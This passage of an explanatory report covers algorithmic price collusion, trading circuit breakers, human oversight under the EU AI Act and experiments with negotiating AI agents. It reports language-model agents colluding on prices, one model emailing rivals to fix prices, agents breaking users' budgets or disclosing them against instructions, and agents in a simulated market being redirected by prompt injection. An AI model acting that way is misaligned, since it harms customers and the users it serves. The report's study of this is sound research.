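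On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. From there, the same two rules would have taken 51 rounds to get back to the peak, so the first spiral may have run for weeks before anybody looked. Anderson (2011) noted in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the price climbed again after the reset, reaching $237.19 by 23 April. A maximum price in either program would have prevented both spirals.

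### How programs can learn to keep prices high

Nobody was going to pay $23 million for the book, so the spiral earned the sellers nothing. Customers lose much more when programs settle on an inflated price that people will still pay.

Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day if both charge a high price and $6 a day if both charge a low one. A shop that cuts its price alone earns $15 that day. If the other shop never reacts, cutting earns more. But if the other shop also cuts its price the next day, and both stay low for four days before going back up, the first shop earns 15 + 4 × 6 = $39 over the five days, when it would have earned $50 by keeping its price high. A single day of retaliation would be too short to deter the cut, because the first shop would earn $21 over two days instead of $20.

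Economists call the four days of low prices a punishment. Keeping prices high this way without an agreement is called tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple pricing programs would learn tacit collusion by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

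They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, here the prices that the sellers charged recently, and each column is a price the program could charge now. The cell holds the total future profit that the program expects from that choice. After each round, the program updates one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

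The learning rate α sets how much one experience counts, and δ sets how much a dollar next round is worth relative to a dollar now. The program sometimes picks a price at random so that it keeps learning about prices that have looked bad.

Take the two shops again, with δ at 0.95 and α at 0.1. Charging the high price for ever is worth 10/(1 − 0.95), or $200. Suppose the program has wrongly estimated that a price cut is worth $210. It tries one and earns $15, but the next situation is worth only about $185, because four cheap days come first. The new estimate is

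0.9 × 210 + 0.1 × (15 + 0.95 × 185) = $208.08.

Each further attempt pulls the estimate closer to $191. Once it falls below $200, the program stops cutting its price except when it experiments.

The programs in the study consistently learned to charge prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one cut its price, the other responded with cuts, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Prices were lower with three or four sellers, but still well above the competitive level. The result held when sellers had different costs and when demand changed randomly.

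The punishments help distinguish collusion from bad learning, which can also produce high prices. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs kept prices up by holding back output. Programs with no memory held back even more than the others, although they could not punish a rival because they could not remember its last move. These programs had probably just failed to find the best strategy, and a firm would soon replace software like that.

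### Objections to the simulations

Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, and even at one a minute they would take nearly a year of stable market conditions. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this problem but add that prices began to rise much earlier. A company could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation first. But Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) that collusion broke down when programs trained this way met rivals they had not trained with, because each had learned to respond to the behavior of one particular opponent.

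Small changes in a pricing program's design can also affect the prices it reaches. A basic Q-learning program learns only about the price it charged. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) compares it with a version that also works out, after each round, what every other price would have earned. When the programs were set to maximize only immediate profit, the second version brought prices down to the competitive level, while the basic version could end up near the monopoly price. Few companies publish how their pricing software works, so outsiders can't tell which result is closer to real markets.

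### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but there is no list of which ones bought it. So Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for abrupt shifts in stations' pricing habits, such as how often they changed prices. Most of the shifts they found came around the time the software arrived. About 30 per cent of stations had several shifts within four weeks.

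Simply comparing these stations with the rest could mislead, because a manager might buy software for reasons that also affect profits. The researchers therefore relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to reflect local conditions around a single station.

Margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations that had a local competitor. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without one should have gained too. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to a 2020 version of the study. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted it, which would fit programs that needed time to learn.

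The researchers could not observe the software itself, so they may have misclassified some stations. They also did not see one program punish another for a price cut. Still, margins rose only when both stations had changed, which is hard to explain unless competition between them had weakened.

### Trading programs that hold back

Something similar may be possible in financial markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated several traders who have private information about what an asset is worth. A large order moves the price and reveals some of that information, so they all do better if everybody trades cautiously. Normally they can't rely on each other to be cautious, because each gains by trading a little more than the others.

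When learning programs replaced the traders, they earned more than competition should have allowed. One of the two ways they did this was a price-trigger strategy, which they learned in fairly calm markets. If the price moved more than cautious trading could explain, the programs traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits.

In noisier markets, the collusion came from a shared flaw in how the programs learned. When an aggressive order loses a lot of money through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of that choice and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. After a lucky win, the program repeats the choice, and the later results correct its estimate. Programs with this flaw therefore all drift towards caution. Either way, other investors lose because prices contain less information.

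Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers write that there was none. The dispute is partly about the word, since economists usually define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices away from the competitive level. The price trigger fits that definition. The learning flaw, which better software might remove, does not fit because no trader is punished.

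### Language models as price setters

The objection about slow learning is weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about pricing before they set their first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, expanded 2025), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of models set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The models kept notes from round to round and could not contact each other. Within 300 rounds, pairs running on GPT-4 were charging well above the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude.

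The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version included a warning not to do anything that would undermine profits, and another included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first. The models' notes often mentioned the danger of a price war. A shopkeeper could unknowingly raise prices across a whole market with a harmless-looking sentence.

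Models that can talk to each other may be able to collude without learning anything from prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that sellers run by language models colluded more when they could exchange messages, and that some models colluded more readily than others. In February 2026 the company Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which AI agents ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its three rivals and persuaded them to charge the same prices. This is ordinary price fixing, which leaves written evidence, and it is closer to bargaining between AI agents than to the behavior of the pricing programs, which learned without communicating.

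These experiments used small, simple markets, often with the same model on both sides. Real shops have more competitors, and customers who go elsewhere. No study has yet examined pricing by language models in a real market, as the petrol study did for older software.

### What the law covers

Under competition law in the United States and the European Union, collusion generally requires some agreement or coordination between firms. High prices alone are not illegal, so a firm probably breaks no law if its pricing program learns by itself to answer price cuts with price cuts.

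Court cases have instead concerned competitors who use the same software. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 over a program that used landlords' private data to recommend rents to other landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company agreed to stop using competitors' current private data in this way. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* for a group of Las Vegas hotels that had each bought the same pricing software. The guests who sued had not shown that the hotels agreed with one another or pooled confidential information through the software.

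Two states have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has banned software that coordinates rents between landlords, even if the landlords never made an agreement. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids pressuring a business to follow the recommendations of pricing software that its competitors also use. Both laws cover shared software, so they would not apply to two petrol stations whose separate programs had each learned not to cut prices.

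## How people supervise contests they cannot watch

A person supervising a trading program may have less than a second to decide whether anything is wrong, while a competition authority can spend years studying petrol prices before it decides. The frequent crashes that Johnson and colleagues described took less than 0.65 seconds, about the time a chess grandmaster needs to recognise a checkmate, and the upward spikes took less than 0.95 seconds.

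People cannot approve each order because there are too many. In 2012, Knight Capital's faulty program made about 1,500 trades a second. At that rate, a firm would need 7,500 people to review the trades if each review took five seconds, and many prices would change before the reviewers answered. People therefore set limits in advance, build automatic controls that slow or stop trading, and study the records later.

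### Limits set before trading starts

In the United States, orders reach an exchange through a broker, which must check them first. The SEC adopted this market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), brokers need controls that block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appear to be mistakes. The broker's surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades, according to the rule's text on GovInfo.

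Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million and has already used $9.8 million. The broker's program automatically rejects a new order for $300,000. It also rejects an order to pay $1,000 for a share that trades at $10. A person made both decisions days or months earlier by setting the limits.

That person may have chosen badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the private body that oversees US brokers, lists common failings. Some firms set limits too high for their business, or had no proper procedure for lowering a limit again after a temporary increase. Others relied on several separate systems without considering the total. A firm with ten connections to exchanges and a $5 million limit on each can have $50 million at risk. A limit also needs software to enforce it, which Knight lacked for the $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up.

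The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, govern how firms build and run their programs. A firm must test a new program away from the live market. Every year it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages they dealt with in the previous six months. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alarms that go off within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange.

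Five seconds is fast for a person, but in that time a program like Knight's would have made about 7,500 trades, which the kill switch cannot undo. A firm that has bought $100 million of shares by mistake still owns them after pressing the switch and has to sell them for whatever it can get.

These measures work best against a broken program or a customer who cannot pay. They would probably not have stopped the mutual fund's sale in May 2010, because the fund could afford it and its program ran as instructed.

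### Brakes on the whole market

An exchange can pause trading for everyone at once, as the Chicago exchange did for five seconds that afternoon. A circuit breaker is a rule that does this automatically when prices move too far too fast. US markets have one kind for the whole market and another for individual stocks. The table is based on *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the SEC's website for investors.

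| Brake | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous day's close | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | No more trading that day |
| Price band for one share | Price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause |

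For most large companies, the band of allowed prices runs from 5 per cent below to 5 per cent above the share's average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $100, the exchanges' computers will not allow a trade at $94, even in a crash that lasts a tenth of a second.

A slower fall can stay within the price band, as in the simulated crashes with AI agents, because the average on which the band is based falls too. A share that loses 6 per cent every five minutes is only about 3 per cent below its recent average, so it could lose 31 per cent in half an hour without touching the band.

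Exchanges have had trouble choosing the thresholds for market-wide trading halts. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and advisers from trading and investment firms, gives the history. The first market-wide circuit breaker followed the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day. It halted trading after a fall of 250 points, then about 12 per cent. By October 1997 the trigger was 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was only 4.5 per cent. The resulting halt seemed unnecessary, since the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10 per cent, which proved too high to halt trading in the crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent in an afternoon.

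The present thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on each of four days within a week and a half. Each time, the exchanges halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Prices became steadier soon after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

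The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market. That may be true, but nobody can observe the same four days without halts, and the exchanges were judging their own rules. Vereckey reported in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and thought the market would probably have managed without them.

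The Chicago exchange's staff still halted futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, although they were expecting the call and knew what to do. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

### More than a thousand halts in one day

US share prices fell sharply when markets opened on 24 August 2015. By the end of the day, exchanges had imposed 1,278 trading halts under the price-band rules, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds that trade like shares), an average of more than three halts each.

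A fund of this kind holds a basket of shares, and trading firms normally keep its price close to the value of the basket. If the fund gets too cheap, they buy units and sell the shares. To do this safely, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them. That morning, many shares had not started trading. The New York Stock Exchange partly relies on people to open trading on volatile days, and by 9:35, five minutes after the usual start, it had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 shares. These figures are from an SEC staff study summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

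Firms that could not value a fund reduced their offers. In the opening minutes, the quantity of exchange-traded products on offer near the current price was more than 90 per cent below normal. Sell orders then pushed a fund's price to the edge of the band, and the exchange paused trading in it. A pause gave people time to think, but it also removed another price that firms could have used to value or hedge other funds. Late openings cannot explain all the swings, since a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all of those shares had opened on time. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halt.

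While the price bands were repeatedly stopping the same funds, the market-wide brake did not come on. The largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8 per cent, past the 7 per cent threshold, and the shares it held were down about 8 per cent. But the official index, which controls the brake, was wrong for about 12 minutes. It showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent because it used Friday's closing price for every New York share that had not yet opened there. If shares worth 60 per cent of an index have fallen by 8 per cent and the rest still carry old prices, the index shows a fall of 4.8 per cent.

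Some exchanges later tried to prevent repeated halts by changing how trading restarts. If the reopening price would be too far from the last reference price, the exchange extends the pause and widens the permitted range. In March 2020, funds on exchanges with this procedure were less likely to be paused again soon after reopening than funds on Nasdaq, which did not yet have it.

### Selling before the halt

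A brake can also change what traders do before it comes on. Suppose an investor has borrowed money to buy shares and has to repay some of it by tonight. The market is down 6 per cent and will close for the day if the fall reaches 7 per cent. She may have only minutes left to sell, so she sells now. Others in her position do the same, and their selling pushes the market towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

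China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7. Both halts were triggered on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for only 14 minutes in total, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had amplified volatility, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

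The threshold for closing the market was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short break, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. US exchanges had already faced this problem in October 1997. Their second threshold was also close to the first and ended trading for the day, and prices reached it 24 minutes after the market reopened. Many people in the industry later thought the design might have added to the selling.

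In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment. Researchers disagree about whether a magnet effect caused the halts, because investors had other reasons to sell that week.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market that has a circuit breaker with one that does not. A halt traps investors in positions they may need to change, so they want to hold fewer shares as it approaches. The price then has to fall until somebody is willing to take those shares. The paper also finds that in E-mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020, prices became more volatile and trading increased as the market approached the threshold for a halt, as the model predicted. But prices are usually volatile during large falls anyway,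 and the data include no US market without a breaker for comparison.

Exchanges dispute that this happens in practice. The World Federation of Exchanges, their trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. The Working Group added that on 16 March the S&P 500 was down as much as 12.2 per cent after the first halt but never reached the second threshold, at 13. Neither is strong evidence. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on 16 March came after one second, so a rush had little time to build up. A 15-minute break is also less frightening than a closed market, and prices have never reached the 20 per cent threshold, which is the US one most like China's.

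Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets where prices normally move a lot. He also thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorder, such as the disappearance of offers to buy, rather than halt trading because of the size of a fall alone. But somebody would have to define disorder precisely enough for a program to detect it, or leave the decision to people who may need a minute to make it.

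### Records for later

Regulators took nearly five months to publish their full account of the 2010 crash, partly because they had to assemble records from many exchanges and firms. The SEC responded by ordering a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order for US shares and share options from the broker to the exchange, including any changes, until it trades or is cancelled. It also records the losing orders in a race, which ordinary market data leave out.

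The database still leaves out futures, even though the crash of 2010 began in a futures contract. The plan for the database also allowed brokers' clocks to be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, thousands of times the winning margin in a typical London race, so investigators may be unable to tell which of two brokers acted first. The records also show what a firm's program did, but not why it did it.

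Cost has become the main dispute. According to SEC figures in PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026), the audit trail was estimated in 2016 to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but its budget was more than $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026. In July 2025 a federal court ruled against the SEC's funding arrangement for it in a suit brought by the trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group. The court put its decision on hold while the SEC studied the costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025).

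In March 2026, the SEC (2026) approved cuts that should save $50 million to $70 million a year. One of the cuts lets the exchanges delete data older than three years. US authorities charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, so an investigation that slow could now begin after the exchanges had deleted the evidence.

The SEC opened a review of the whole system in April. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the brokers' trade association SIFMA, argues that the agency should run the database itself and pay for it from its own budget. The exchanges now run it and the industry pays, so the people who decide how much to record do not bear the full cost.

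### Contests without a referee

Exchanges and regulators supervise share trading. An exchange can reject an order or change the rules of competition, for example by adopting batch auctions, and regulators also oversee trades made away from the exchanges. Nobody has similar authority over the other contests. Crypto trading is a partial exception, because each exchange can halt its own market but nobody can halt all of them at once.

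| | US share trading | Email, web access and advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Firms known to a broker or an exchange | Anyone, often under a false name |
| Who can stop everything | The exchanges and FINRA, acting together | Nobody |
| Who holds the records | One shared database | Each company separately |
| Who makes the rules | Exchanges and regulators | Mostly large companies, for their own services |

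Without a referee, a company can at least check a sample of its own program's decisions. Suppose one in 2,000 messages in a provider's junk folders is legitimate, and an employee reads 1,000 of them. The employee has a 61 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. If the employee reads 6,000 messages and all are spam, the provider can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 2,000 is legitimate.

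Sampling works less well when the mistakes all fall on one sender. If a filter blocks all 5,000 copies of a charity's newsletter on a day when the provider handles 20 billion messages, a random sample of a million would probably not contain a single copy, and the overall error rate would look very low. Sampling also requires a reviewer who can recognise the right answer, and a person looking at the record of a website visit may be no better than the detector at recognising a disguised bot.

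Outside auditors can avoid that last problem by using visitors or messages whose nature they already know. Adalytics did this with its three crawlers, and researchers do it when they open test accounts to see where a mail provider puts political messages. Such tests can prove that a filter makes mistakes, but they seldom show which company in a long chain made them. They also seldom show how common the mistakes are, because the test cases are not typical. If the auditor has something to sell, the audited company can easily question its motives.

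Blocklist operators rely on the people harmed by mistakes to report them. A sender who discovers that their address is on a list can usually ask the operator to remove it. But a program may add the address within minutes, while an appeal can take days and only helps someone who knows which list to complain to. A person who never received a job offer because it was blocked will not appeal, and neither will a shopper who gives up when a page fails to load. A company that judges its filter by the number of complaints will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

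Governments, researchers and victims can also put pressure on a few intermediaries that offenders would find hard to replace, such as the banks that took payments for spammers. This has no effect on offenders who do not need those intermediaries.

The intermediary also becomes a kind of private referee. Google decides what a sender must do to reach Gmail users, and Cloudflare's settings affect who can read a large part of the web. Stock exchanges also have their own interests, since they sell traders faster access, but in the United States they generally have to submit rule changes to the SEC for public comment. A mail provider, by contrast, can change its filter overnight and keep the change secret from spammers and everyone else.

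### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state with a button or something similar. The article also identifies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, as a risk.

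The duty was meant to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

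Ordinary trading programs, spam filters, bot detectors and advertising auctions are not on the high-risk list, so most of the older contests fall outside Article 14. But the law will cover some systems that act faster than people can. A program that protects an electricity grid may have to disconnect a faulty line within about a tenth of a second, and nobody can reverse that decision before it takes effect.

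Article 14 probably allows such a system, because it does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the oversight measures have to suit the risk and the system's autonomy. A regulator could accept preset limits, alarms and a stop button, much as EU trading rules do. People would then oversee the system as a whole and see most of its individual decisions only afterwards, if at all.

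The stop button raises two further problems. The first is that somebody has to notice the fault before pressing the button. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene, a figure that leaves out the time between the start of the problem and that decision. The second is that stopping may not be safe if the other side keeps going. A provider that switches off a faulty spam filter has to choose between delivering all the spam and holding back all the mail. A program that defends something can be stopped safely only if a simpler defence can take over.

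In recruitment, applicants use language models to write applications and employers use programs to sort them, so this is already a contest between machines, and the employer's program is on the high-risk list. Suppose a program rejects 9,500 of 10,000 applicants. A person who spent two minutes on each rejection would need about eight weeks of full-time work. If the employer allows one day, the reviewer has three seconds for each and will approve nearly all the rejections. The reviewer may be able to reverse any decision, and may understand automation bias, but will not have time to find the mistakes. A delay in hiring won't burn out a line, however, so the employer could slow the program down or pay for more reviewers.

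## AI agents against AI agents: experiments and cases so far

When a buyer and a seller both send AI agents to haggle, neither person may see the conversation until the deal is done.

Most of the evidence about encounters between AI agents comes from laboratory experiments. Outside the lab, companies already use agents to bargain, though often with a person on the other side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. On Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers.

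### Haggling over a price

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, from electronics to houses, in a laboratory study titled *The Automated but Risky Game*. The seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, set at one of five levels. For a $1,000 phone that cost the seller $800, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $900, $800 and $640. At $640 no deal could suit both sides, so the agents should have ended the negotiation without one. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, for a total of 20,250 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each.

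Stronger models got better deals. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, played both sides, the buyer got an average of 6.1 per cent off the retail price. When it bought from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, it got 17.4 per cent off, and the seller took in 14 per cent less. When GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, it got only 3 per cent off and paid about 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 had when playing both sides.

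The 14 per cent is lost revenue, and profit could fall by a much larger percentage. If two strong agents would agree on $940 for the phone, a weak agent selling it would get about $807, and the profit would fall from $140 to $7. The percentages are rough. They come from 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, in which the average purchase cost about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably dominate the totals.

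Some agents also broke the limits their users had set.

| Model | Bought above the budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer, but it exceeded its budget about seven times as often as GPT-4o mini. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on a $1,000 iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. A payment program that rejected anything over $500 would have prevented this, much as a broker's limits block an oversized order.

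Some buyer agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. Their instructions said not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but they told the seller when asked, and the seller used the figure as a starting point for bargaining. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. Average discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer with little money can complete a purchase only at a large discount.

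### Newer models and harder bargaining

Most of the models in that study are now old. For *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 laboratory negotiations among five of the strongest models available to them. Each agent had a secret limit, the most it could pay or the least it could accept. If the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100, a deal creates a surplus of $40, and the price determines how it is split. At $90, the seller gets $30 and the buyer gets $10.

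In this tournament, the best model had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement, though one might expect hard bargaining to lose deals. It opened with an extreme price and then made measured concessions. A seller who starts at $120 and comes down in steps will sell to an eager buyer at a high price and can still reach a deal with a reluctant one at a lower price. Buyers' agents that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the surplus and completed the fewest deals.

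An agent can be friendly in a negotiation while conceding very little. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Those with a warm manner did better, and the researchers concluded that principles from human negotiation still applied.

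Bergemann and colleagues found that even the stronger models sometimes accepted deals that lost money, or failed to walk away when no good deal was possible. The researchers suspect that training makes models too agreeable for negotiation, and they tried to correct this in two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Training on examples of good negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. After a second stage, which rewarded results against a fixed opponent, the models closed more deals again but lost some of the gain in surplus. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad price, so the models learned to close deals.

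Even perfect bargainers would miss some worthwhile deals. Suppose the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $70. The seller doesn't know the buyer's limit and may hold out for $80, since many other buyers would pay that. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under general conditions, no set of bargaining rules can secure every worthwhile trade when both sides keep their limits secret, unless an outsider subsidises the trading.

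Agents can also waste time on deals they do complete. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a simulated supply contract, where the buyer knew more about demand than the seller did. The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains, before any deduction for delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, while ideal players would have needed 1.25. Such delay matters more for perishable goods. If each extra round cost 5 per cent of the contract's value, the delay would reduce that value by about 8 per cent.

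### Trials with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which employees at the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings. A model interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each participant got $100 to spend, and the agents then negotiated without asking anyone for approval. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants handed over the goods.

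Participants carried out the deals from only one of four simultaneous markets, and in that one every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In two of the other three, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The comparison between models therefore used real people's preferences and possessions, but no real money depended on it.

Participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are roughly 12 to 13 per cent of the $20 average price. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one market, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

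The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

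A seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't find out that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. But the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and they had little reason to cheat one another.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed with a book exchange across six offices. After a five-minute chat, agents predicted which of two books their users would prefer and were right for 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. The agents traded well, and most of the shortfall came from how little they knew about their users, which better negotiation could not make up for.

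### Markets where the first answer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, and paid. Agents for the businesses answered and made offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

A customer might want flautas, outdoor seating and live music, and the purchase counted only if it met every requirement. If the meal normally cost $20, the researchers valued a complete match at $40, so a customer whose agent paid $18 for one gained $22. If the agent paid $18 to a restaurant without live music, the customer lost $18.

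When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

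One reason may be that the agents rarely waited to compare offers. Every model chose the first offer to arrive in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and some almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, although it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. Being listed first in the search results had little effect on the strongest models' choices.

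If real shopping agents behaved this way, a restaurant could gain more from a faster computer than from better food or lower prices, and would have the same reason to spend on speed as trading firms do. But a shopping agent, unlike a stock exchange, does not need to give priority to the first message it receives. It could collect offers for a minute and then choose the best, as a batch auction does. Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm, so the harm to customers depends on how often a better offer arrives later.

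The researchers also let some businesses cheat. These businesses' descriptions contained false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the model that reads it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the cheating business after a prompt injection. False awards and reviews also worked on the two open models.

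This test probably overstates how well the resistant models resist manipulation. The cheating businesses could not revise their texts after a failure, whereas a real dishonest seller, like a spammer, could keep rewriting a description until agents started buying. The market also had no memory, so a cheated customer could not leave a bad review.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

Applicants' language models already compete against employers' sorting programs in real hiring. A model can write a letter that mentions every requirement in the job advertisement, and the employer's program may rank applicants by how well their letters match the advertisement. Once most letters mention every requirement, the ranking depends on small differences in wording that are a poor guide to who can do the job.

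The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why effort can carry information. Suppose a carefully tailored letter raises an applicant's expected earnings by $3. A good programmer quickly understands what the job needs and can write the letter with $1 worth of time. A weaker one would need $5 worth and sends a standard letter instead. If B is the benefit of the letter and c the cost of writing it, the letter separates the two as long as

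c(good) < B < c(weak).

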